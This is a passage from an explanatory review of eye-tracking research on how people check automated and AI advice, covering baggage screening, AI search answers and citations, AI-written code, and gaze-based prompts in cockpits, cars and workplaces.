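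| Huegli and colleagues, 2022 | 100 screeners | 12.5% | No |
| Huegli and colleagues, 2025 | 112 screeners | 24% | No |
| Airports, including projected images and tests | Screeners | 2–4% | |

As in breast screening, people miss more targets when targets are rare. They become less inclined to report a threat, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. Rarity also lowers the share of marks that are on real threats. Bombs accounted for 48 of the 80 marks (60%) in the 2025 experiment and 12 of the 46 (26%) in the 2022 experiment. If one real bag in 10,000 contained a bomb, and the software marked 75% of bombs and 9% of harmless bags, only about one mark in 1,200 would be on a bomb. Screeners used to such odds might look at marks much more briefly than the participants in either experiment did, so gaze data from a laboratory may not show how screeners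 check at work.

Of these baggage studies, only Goh's dissertation recorded gaze with an automated aid. It supports the claim that direct cues make people look longer at the threats they mark, but there is no comparable evidence yet on whether such cues make professional screeners search less of the bag.

Recent eye-tracking studies of professional screeners have mostly addressed questions other than how they use automated threat detection. Kierzkowski, Kisiel and colleagues (2025), in *Research on the Use of Eye-Tracking in Marking Prohibited Items*, found a significant error in using hit rates to judge whether a screener has correctly identified a prohibited item. If the scores are wrong, researchers may also misjudge how well gaze predicts misses. QUT (2024), an Australian university, describes a study that recorded the eye movements of 39 screeners at work in an international airport.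 The screeners changed how the images looked on the screen and asked colleagues whether an object was a threat. Asking a colleague can be a good check, but an eye tracker aimed at the X-ray won't record it.

*Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025), an announcement from the Swiss research centre CASRA, describes a more direct test. Airport security officers screened cabin baggage with and without software that highlights knives and guns, while an eye tracker recorded measures such as how long they fixated on the threats. CASRA said it would share the findings once it had analysed the data. Longer fixations on highlighted weapons would be consistent with Goh's result. As with mammograms, testing whether officers neglect the rest of the image would require gaze data on threats the software did not highlight.

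## How people read AI-generated answers and check their sources

A person who asks a chatbot a question usually gets a few paragraphs of text, often with small numbered links to web pages. The evidence for the answer is on those pages, so checking it takes more steps than checking a diagnosis displayed beside the X-ray. The reader has to read the claim, notice the citation, open the source, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim.

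| Step | What gaze can show | What a log of clicks and pages can add |
|---|---|---|
| Read the claim | Fixations on the sentence | That the sentence was on the screen |
| Notice the citation | A fixation on or near the marker | That the pointer passed over it |
| Open the source | Little by itself | Which page opened, and when |
| Find the passage | Fixations on the passage | Which part of the page was on the screen |
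| Compare the two | Moves between the claim and the passage | Switches between browser tabs |

Without the log, software can't detect that the same spot on the screen showed the answer at one moment and a government report at the next.

*From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) points out that an AI answer can cite a page that doesn't support the linked sentence, so readers can't skip the later steps and trust the link.

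### Measures of reading

**First-pass time** is the time a reader spends on a word or sentence from first fixating it until the eyes leave it. **Total reading time** also includes any later fixations. **Skipping** means passing over a word without fixating it. A **regression** is a move back to earlier text. *Comprehending Python Repetition Structures* (2026), a study of novice programmers, counts moves back within a line as well as to previous lines.

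Suppose a reader fixates "41%" for 250 milliseconds and again for 200 before moving on, then comes back later for 300. The first-pass time is 450 milliseconds, the total reading time is 750, and there is one regression to the number. If she had skipped the number at first and come back to it later, she would have no first-pass time for it.

When an answer and its source are both on the screen, gaze transitions between them can be interpreted like those between a diagnosis and an X-ray. When the source opens in another tab, each comparison takes a click, so people will probably switch less often and rely more on memory.

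### Why a slow reader may not be a sceptical one

Long or unfamiliar words slow readers down whether or not they doubt the claim. Readers often skip short, common words because they can identify them without looking straight at them. They may notice a citation marker in the same way, so the lack of a fixation on the marker is weak evidence that they overlooked it.

Reading time also depends on how predictable the text is. Researchers measure this with surprisal:

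surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

People tend to spend longer on words with higher surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/64 has 6 bits. According to NSF's *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities*, language models are good at predicting how readers respond to an unexpected word, but much worse at explaining what happens when confused readers go back to earlier text. These backward eye movements, called regressions, are therefore not just a response to surprising words, and they may come from confusion rather than doubt.

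Language models tend to produce likely words, so many of their errors read smoothly. "41% of commuters" is about as predictable as "14% of commuters", so a reader who doesn't know the true figure has no reason to slow down at the false one. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) recorded the brain activity of 27 people as they viewed AI-generated text. Their brain responses to false words differed from those to other words only when they recognised the error.

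Differences in reading speed also make total reading time hard to interpret. Someone who reads a 300-word answer once at 150 words a minute takes two minutes, and so does someone who reads it twice at 300 words a minute. First-pass time and regressions would distinguish these two readers. Researchers can also compare each person's reading speed on the answer with their speed on similar text.

It isn't clear whether AI-written text is generally slower or faster to read. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) describes an experiment in which readers fixated longer on AI-generated text than on human writing. *Reading the readers mind through eye tracking*, a study of 13 people, also found differences in fixations. However, Brown (2025) reports in *Do not assume that text generated by artificial intelligence is interchangeable* that AI text was easier to skim. Experiments on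 checking therefore need true and false answers written in the same style, as in the fact-checking task by Sun and colleagues.

### AI summaries and ordinary search results

In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) recorded 36 people as they used search pages with an AI Overview (Google's AI-written summary) above ten ordinary results. Each person did ten tasks, such as finding out how much the average American gives to charity.

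| Average fixation time | AI Overview | Ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 27.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Finding a fact | 32.9 s | 13.5 s |
| Understanding a topic | 25.9 s | 18.5 s |
| Analysing a topic | 26.0 s | 14.1 s |
| Per word of text, all tasks | 170 ms | 34 ms |

The difference for understanding a topic could be due to chance. At a reading speed of four words a second, people spent long enough to read about two-thirds of the overview but only a seventh of the results.

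Position probably explains some of this. The overview always came first, and people had to scroll to see more than half of the page. In an earlier study that Allawati and colleagues cite, a single direct answer at the top took 50% of fixation time, not far below the overview's 59%. But position can't be the only reason, because in another study people looked most at the first ordinary result even when advertisements came before it.

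The experiment can't show whether people checked the overview's sources, because the researchers had removed its links. Four participants said they distrusted the overview partly because it lacked sources. Eight mentioned the need to check AI summaries, and some said they had used the ordinary results to do so. Time on those results could include such checks, but people may also have been looking for something the overview left out. The researchers planted no errors, so they couldn't test whether spending more time on the results helped people catch a false claim.

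Where a claim appears in an answer may also affect whether people read it. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) found that readers of chatbot responses focused most on the early part, but that they reached the end of short responses quickly and reread them. An error near the end of a long answer may therefore get less scrutiny than the same error in a short one.

A chatbot's text can also draw attention away from raw data already on the screen. In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026), people playing a rescue game looked less at the game when they had a chatbot's guidance, and novices turned to the chat more than experts did. Players with guidance rescued more victims per step, but their overall success didn't improve. Looking less at the game may have been efficient while the guidance was good, but it could be risky if the guidance were wrong.

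### Seeing a citation and reading its source

People seldom open the sources that AI summaries cite. Pew Research Center found in browsing data from March 2025 that Google users clicked a link in the AI summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. These clicks don't show how many people looked at the links without opening them. Users ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one. Searches that produce a summary may be easier to answer, so the summary may not have caused the whole difference.

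He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, had 394 people use a chatbot to research a controversial topic and write a short essay. They compared four ways of showing sources, plus a version with none. Participants moved the pointer onto the source cards about 25 times on average when the cards were always visible, below the answer or beside it, compared with 4 to 5 times when they had to open a list or hover over a marker to see them.

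Participants rarely clicked through to a source in any layout. They did so 0.85 times on average when they had to open a list, and 0.32 times when they could hover to see a preview. The preview showed the source's title, website and a short extract, which may have been enough to check some claims. He and Liu recorded pointer movements instead of gaze, and some hovers may have been accidental because the pointer can easily cross large cards during scrolling.

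A visible source may also persuade people who don't read it. Participants who had the cards beside the answer increased their agreement with the claims about the topic more than participants without sources did. An eye tracker could show whether those with the cards read the extracts or only noticed that the cards were there.

*Attribution Gradients* (2025) reports that one participant took 47 seconds to read an answer, open the source and ask a document chatbot about it. That is about as long as people in the search study spent looking at the whole results page. At that rate, checking ten claims would take nearly eight minutes. The chatbot's reply is also AI output, so time spent reading it shouldn't count as time on the raw data.

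### Highlighted uncertainty

Some systems colour the words that the model was least sure of, so that readers know what to check. These colours are easy to misread because, as *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) explains, they show uncertainty about individual tokens (words or pieces of words), not about meaning. A model may give "about" and "roughly" similar probabilities, although the choice makes no difference to the reader, yet give a high probability to a false figure.

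*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertain tokens made people agree with the AI more often overall. Showing uncertainty about the relations stated in an answer didn't raise agreement, but people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches. They may have treated the uncertainty information as a substitute for checking. Earlier research found that highlighting reduced overreliance, so the effect probably depends on the task and the design.

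Neither result comes from eye tracking, which could show whether readers study the words highlighted in colour and skim the rest, as radiologists may skim unmarked tissue. The important test would be whether readers look closely at a false claim that isn't highlighted.

### AI-written code

Checking code means comparing it with what it is supposed to do. The raw data for this comparison may be the programmer's request, a set of tests, or the program's behaviour when it runs.

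In *An Eye for AI*, Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz (2026) tracked the eye movements of 35 professional and student developers while an AI tool suggested code as they worked. The developers never looked at about half of the suggestions, and looked at the rest for about 0.9 seconds on average, or roughly three fixations. They used fewer than a quarter of the ones they looked at. Short looks are reasonable for rejected suggestions, so an average that includes them can't show how carefully the developers checked the code they accepted.

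*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people review code differently when they think an AI wrote it. Thirty-two software professionals reviewed four human-written files in which the researchers had labelled some segments as AI-generated. Reviewers spent longer on a segment when it had the label, by up to 15 seconds (60%) for a complex one. The difference was negligible for short segments, so reading the label probably doesn't account for all the extra time.

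The length of reviewers' saccades didn't change, so Khojah and colleagues concluded that the reviewers had spent longer on the labelled code but hadn't read it more thoroughly. That doesn't necessarily follow, because someone who reads every line twice makes saccades of about the same length as someone who reads every line once. The number of regressions would be a better test. The researchers also planted faults in the files but didn't score whether reviewers found them, so we can't tell whether the extra time helped.

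The label included the request that had supposedly produced the code. Seven reviewers said they treated the request as a requirement and checked the code against it, and their eyes moved back and forth between the two. This is some of the clearest evidence of cross-checking in AI-written text, because the reviewers' gaze matched what they said they were doing.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, measured how well 28 participants found and fixed errors in code written by GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. The researchers wrote requests that led Copilot to make mistakes, such as giving a lion feathers in a zoo program. The half of the participants who knew that Copilot had written the code did better, searched more and reported a higher workload.

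Participants also switched often between the code and its comments, the notes that explain what the code does. When the same AI writes both, comparing them can reveal a contradiction but not a mistake that appears in both. A request written by a person is better evidence of what the code should do than the AI's comments.

Khojah and colleagues cite a study in which the time people spent looking at faulty code correlated with the number of faults they found. But SR Research's *Eye-Movement Indices of Reading While Debugging Python Source Code* reports that people reread code with syntax errors (violations of the programming language's rules) less than correct code, possibly because a reader who spots such an error has no need to look further. Little rereading can therefore mean either that the reader checked carelessly or that they found the error quickly.

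Few of these eye-tracking studies tested whether people caught errors:

| Study | Participants | Planted errors? | Did people catch them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allawati and colleagues, search pages | 36 | No | Not tested |
| Alakmeh and colleagues, code suggestions | 35 | None reported | Not reported |
| Khojah and colleagues, labelled code | 32 | Yes | Not scored |
| Tang and colleagues, Copilot's code | 28 | Yes | More often when they knew its origin |
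| Sun and colleagues, factual claims | 54 | Yes | In 82% of trials with wrong advice |

In the fact-checking task, people rated their confidence at 5.2 out of 7 without advice, 5.9 after correct advice and 5.8 after wrong advice. Wrong advice made them more confident on average, even though they looked at the claim and evidence more than they did with correct advice. The evidence was already on the screen, so they didn't have to open a source and find the passage.

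### An answer with a false figure

Suppose an AI answer says that 41% of a city's commuters cycle to work and cites a transport report. Page 3 of the report says that 41% of households own a bicycle. The figure for commuters, on page 12, is 14%. The report opens beside the answer, and a log records which page is showing.

Ann reads the sentence, glances at the citation and accepts the figure. Ben opens the report and searches for "41%". He reads the paragraph on page 3, looks back at the answer, rereads the paragraph and accepts the figure. Carla opens the report and skims it until she reaches page 12. She reads the passage there, looks back at the answer, checks the passage again and rejects the figure.

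| Measure | Ann | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixations on the citation marker | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opened the report | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time on the report | 0 s | 20 s | 20 s |
| Moves between the answer and the report | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Time on the passage about commuters | 0 s | 0 s | 8 s |
| Moves between the claim and that passage | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Fixations on the marker don't distinguish Ann, Ben and Carla. The log shows that Ann never opened the report, but Ben and Carla look equally careful in it. To tell them apart, the researcher has to measure their gaze on the passage about commuters. This requires identifying the passage beforehand and combining the log with gaze data accurate enough to tell one paragraph from another.

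A fourth reader, Dan, could make the same eye movements as Carla but misread 14% as 41%. The mistake would show only in his decision or in his answer to a question about the report's contents.

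## Interfaces that use gaze to prompt checking

If a doctor is about to accept an AI's diagnosis and an eye tracker shows that she hasn't looked at the X-ray, software can remind her to look. The software runs in a loop, recording her gaze, determining whether she has viewed the information that a check requires, prompting her if she hasn't, and recording how she responds. It should record her decision as well as her gaze after the prompt, because a prompt can get her to look at the X-ray without affecting her judgment.

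Schwerd and Schulte, in *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting in an Aircraft Cockpit*, built such a loop into a jet simulator. Each time the pilot fixates an instrument, the software stores the value on display. It then keeps comparing that value with the current one, using

AD = 1 − e^(−|d| / c)

AD stands for awareness deviation, *d* is the difference between the two values, and *c* is a difference the designers consider large for that instrument. For speed, *c* was 30 knots. If the pilot last saw 300 knots, AD is 0.28 when the aircraft is flying at 310 knots and 0.63 when it is flying at 330. Once AD has stayed above 0.6 for two seconds, a computer voice says "SPEED". A fixation on the speed indicator returns AD to zero, even if the pilot did not take in the number.

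### When and how to prompt

The designer must choose a dwell threshold, which is how long a look must last before an item counts as viewed. Schwerd and Schulte accepted a single fixation. That may be enough for a number on a dial, but it is a very weak test of whether someone has viewed an X-ray. A threshold of several seconds would exclude passing glances, but it would also trigger prompts for experts who need less time.

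An instrument that keeps changing also needs a limit on how long it can go without being looked at. In *Intelligent cockpit*, Lounis, Peysakhovich and Causse (2018) proposed basing these limits on pilots' ordinary behaviour. They recorded 12 airline pilots landing in a simulator and measured how long each instrument went without a fixation. If two alarms were due at once, their proposed assistant would choose between them by how often pilots normally look at each instrument. Because the limits are based on what pilots usually do, they may be stricter or looser than safe flying requires.

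A prompt that comes too early interrupts someone who was about to look anyway. Schwerd and Schulte's system waited two seconds before prompting for altitude and speed, three for the route, and five for warnings and messages. When a doctor is reviewing an AI's diagnosis, a natural time to prompt her is when she clicks to accept it, since until then she may still be planning to look.

The prompt can highlight the data, sound an alert or delay acceptance. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) describes a simulated drone operation in which messages and a flashing red box appeared only if the user wasn't already looking at the relevant area. A highlight interrupts less than a spoken alert, but a user looking elsewhere may miss it.

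In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), when users' trust in an AI was above 8 out of 10, they had to wait 10 seconds after seeing its recommendation before they could decide. The delay reduced inappropriate reliance and made final decisions more accurate. A designer could use gaze instead of trust as the trigger, imposing the same delay on users who haven't looked at the raw data.

### Alerts in the cockpit

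Lounis and colleagues then built their assistant, which gave a spoken alarm when a pilot's gaze departed too far from the recorded norms. They tested it with five airline pilots during a simulated approach and landing. According to Schwerd and Schulte, it redirected the pilots' attention to critical instruments but did not improve their performance, and false alarms lowered its ratings. Five pilots are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The assistant also did not account for the state of the aircraft, so it could sound an alarm about a neglected speed indicator even when the speed was steady.

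Schwerd and Schulte's system avoids that problem by comparing values. Ten pilots flew for half an hour without alerts and then half an hour with them, while simulated gusts kept disturbing their altitude or speed. The table shows their average time to look at the relevant display after a change.

| What changed | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0.93 s | 0.83 s |
| Speed | 1.25 s | 1.09 s |
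| Route | 1.01 s | 1.70 s |
| New warning | 3.96 s | 1.23 s |
| New message | 7.93 s | 3.18 s |

The large gains for warnings and messages came mainly from shortening a few very long delays. But a voice that names an instrument will make people look at it sooner, so flying performance is the better test. Pilots held their speed more accurately with the alerts. They also held altitude somewhat better and followed the route somewhat worse, though both changes could be due to chance. Since the alerts always came in the second session, practice may explain some of the improvement.

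### Showing people where they have looked

Other researchers have shown people a record of their own gaze and let them decide what to do with it. Krupinski and Borah describe a 1990 experiment by Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski in which six radiology residents spent 15 seconds searching each chest X-ray for lung nodules. They then saw each image again with circles around every place where they had looked for more than a second in total. Their performance rose by 16%, and they found more nodules without reporting more false ones. A second look without circles did not improve performance.

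Drew and Williams (2017), in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, got a very different result. In six experiments, 109 people searched for a faint coloured shape, mostly in outdoor photographs, while the software showed them which areas they had or hadn't looked at. The feedback helped in only one experiment, and the benefit disappeared when Drew and Williams repeated that experiment with more frequent targets. In another, a grey mask covered the picture and cleared only where participants looked. Participants took much longer with the mask, but their accuracy hardly changed.

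The feedback in these studies addressed different errors. The circles marked places where a resident's gaze had lingered, so she could recheck nodules she had looked at but not reported. Drew and Williams mostly drew attention to places people hadn't looked, which can't help someone who fixates a target without recognising it. The early studies of radiologists found that readers had looked at or near most of the nodules they missed.

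The tasks differed too. A nodule can resemble a rib or blood vessel, so a resident may dwell on it and wrongly dismiss it. The coloured shape was hard to see but easy to identify, so there was less to reconsider. The circles themselves may also have helped. Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel found in *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images* that a circle around part of an X-ray keeps fixations closer together and makes them land more accurately on the tumour.

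The benefit of seeing one's own gaze also seems to depend on experience. In *Performance changes in lung nodule detection following perceptual feedback of eye movements*, Donovan, Manning and Crawford showed 20 people their gaze on chest X-rays and gave another 20 a second look without it. Feedback improved performance by 3.3% on average. Most of the gain came from first-year radiography students, who improved by 8.4%, while experienced readers didn't benefit. But first-year students who only had a second look improved by 5.3%, and each subgroup had just five people, so the feedback itself may have added little. In an earlier experiment on wrist fractures by the same group, experts got worse after feedback.

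Gaze feedback can also discourage people from looking again when it would help. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, had students search crowded "Where's Waldo?" pictures. In one version, the software greyed out each section after the student looked away from it. Students returned to 13% of sections, compared with 30% without feedback, and their accuracy (hits minus false alarms) was 43%, compared with 57%. They apparently treated grey sections as finished, although one look hadn't covered everything in them. When the sections started grey and cleared on the first look, accuracy rose from 50% to 64%. Neither version helped in a later search for letters. A display that ticks off each source a reader has opened could discourage the reader from going back to it.

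### Driver monitoring

Cars are the largest use of gaze prompts so far. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new types of vehicle since July 2024 (EUR-Lex) and in all new vehicles since July 2026 (Norman, 2026, *EU mandates driver distraction warning tech in cars*). The United Nations vehicle-regulation forum has adopted a regulation based on the European one (GlobalAutoRegs, 2025, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*).

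The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) require a system to warn a driver who looks at the lower part of the cabin, such as her lap, for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more. At 50 km/h, the car covers about 49 metres in 3.5 seconds. The warning must include a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. Drivers can switch the warning off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car.

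The rules leave some gaps. The windscreen area doesn't count as the lower cabin, so they don't require a warning for a driver reading a phone held up in front of the windscreen. A very short glance at the road must not reset the timer, but the manufacturer chooses the cutoff, which must be at least 50 milliseconds. Suppose a driver repeatedly looks at her phone for three seconds and at the road for one. If a one-second glance resets the timer, she never triggers a warning, although she spends three-quarters of her time looking at the phone.

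A review for the European Commission found that drivers commonly glance back and forth like this. It cites another possible limit, a total of more than two seconds looking away from the road in any six-second period, under which her glances would trigger a warning. The official test doesn't cover such glances, because the test driver looks steadily at one point until the warning comes.

A driver may look at the road without paying attention to it. On the test track described earlier, many drivers crashed while looking ahead, and a system that measures only gaze direction would not have warned them. Manufacturers may add ways to detect mind wandering, but the rules don't require them to.

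### Prompts to check an AI's advice

Recent prototypes mostly use gaze to adapt an AI's help, not to prompt people to check it. The assistant in *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) uses gaze to infer when people need help and with what. It improved their recall, though remembering more of what an assistant said is useful only if it was right. *Towards Attention-Aware Large Language Models* (2025) combines eye tracking with recordings of brain activity so that a chatbot can adjust its responses to the user's attention.

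Wu and colleagues' model for suggested alarms detected overreliance while people were still working, and the drone system could direct attention to a neglected area. These are the two parts of a checking prompt, but systems that combine them and have been tested with wrong AI advice still seem rare.

### Glancing to satisfy the monitor

The main objection to these systems is that people will learn to glance at the required area without processing it. In the earlier example, a fixation raised the probability of a check from 50% to 62%, because people who weren't checking fixated the relevant detail less often than people who were. If a prompt makes both groups fixate it in 98% of trials, a fixation leaves the probability at 50% and is no longer evidence of checking.

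The prompt might still help. If it turns a fifth of the unchecked trials into real checks, people will check in 60% of trials instead of 50%. But the gaze record will show a look in 98% of trials, so a hospital that used it to measure checking would greatly overestimate how often its doctors check.

Some evidence suggests that people comply in this empty way. Peltier and Becker describe an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues gave people "speeding tickets" for answering a search task too quickly. People slowed down but were no more accurate, perhaps because they had already decided and were just waiting to answer. The forced pause in *Adjust for Trust* did improve decisions. In that experiment, people had a specific recommendation to reconsider, and the pause came only when they were very trusting.

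Gaze prompts haven't been tested comparably over weeks or months of use. Schwerd and Schulte didn't tell their pilots how the alerts worked, and note that pilots trained on such a system might change their behaviour.

One way to check that people have taken in the data is to require a judgement about it. Before accepting the AI's diagnosis of fluid, the doctor might have to mark the fluid's upper edge on the X-ray. The AI's text must not contain the answer, or she could copy it. Such questions showed which of the students supervising the life-support system had opened the readings without taking them in. Mumaw and Billman also suggest combining gaze with people's own reports or their use of the controls.

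It is less clear whether such questions improve decisions. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested reflective questions along with other support, and reports that users still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. *VArify* (2026) notes that delays and requests for an initial judgement encourage people to reflect but don't show them where the system went wrong. A question about a particular reading might work better because it directs people to the evidence.

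An intervention can also make people more suspicious of all advice, good or bad. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) tested three interventions in an experiment with 400 people: a disclaimer, highlighted uncertainty, and hints instead of a direct answer. All three reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally didn't help people rely on the AI more appropriately. A test of gaze prompts should therefore measure how much good advice people reject as well as how much bad advice they accept.

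### False prompts and workload

If the eye tracker misses a look, the interface will prompt someone who has already checked. As people check more reliably, a larger share of the prompts are false, so they have less reason to take them seriously. Suppose a doctor looks at the X-ray in 90 of 100 cases, and the tracker misses 10% of her looks and records a look in 10% of the cases where she didn't look. She will get 9 false prompts and 9 correct ones. If she looks in 98 cases, she will get about 10 false prompts and 2 correct ones.

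Even with a perfect tracker, an interface would give unnecessary prompts to people who had checked from memory or peripheral vision. In Schwerd and Schulte's experiment, the route alert sometimes sounded when the pilot was on course, and pilots lost trust in it after a few such alerts. The alerts also added to the stress of pilots already under a high workload. People under a high workload are the most likely to neglect an instrument, so they may also get the most interruptions. Schwerd and Schulte suggest longer delays for changes that pilots can predict, and quieter visual prompts for less important information.

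### Privacy and consent

Besides showing whether someone checked, a gaze record may suggest that the person is tired, inexperienced or slow to read. An employer could misread the record, for example by mistaking an expert's few fixations for carelessness.

Under the European driving rules, a system must work without identifying the driver, may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to function, and must operate as a closed loop. A workplace system could do the same by processing gaze data on the user's own device and deleting it once the software has decided whether to prompt. Designers still need some record of how people respond to tell whether the prompts work, but totals for a large group may be enough.

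*From Gaze to Guidance* calls for explicit governance and meaningful user controls. Consent is a weak safeguard at work, because employees may agree to tracking only out of fear of the consequences of refusing. To have a real choice, they would need to be able to turn the tracker off without their manager knowing. Privacy also affects how well the prompts work, since people who expect a manager to read the record have more reason to look at the right places just to appear careful.
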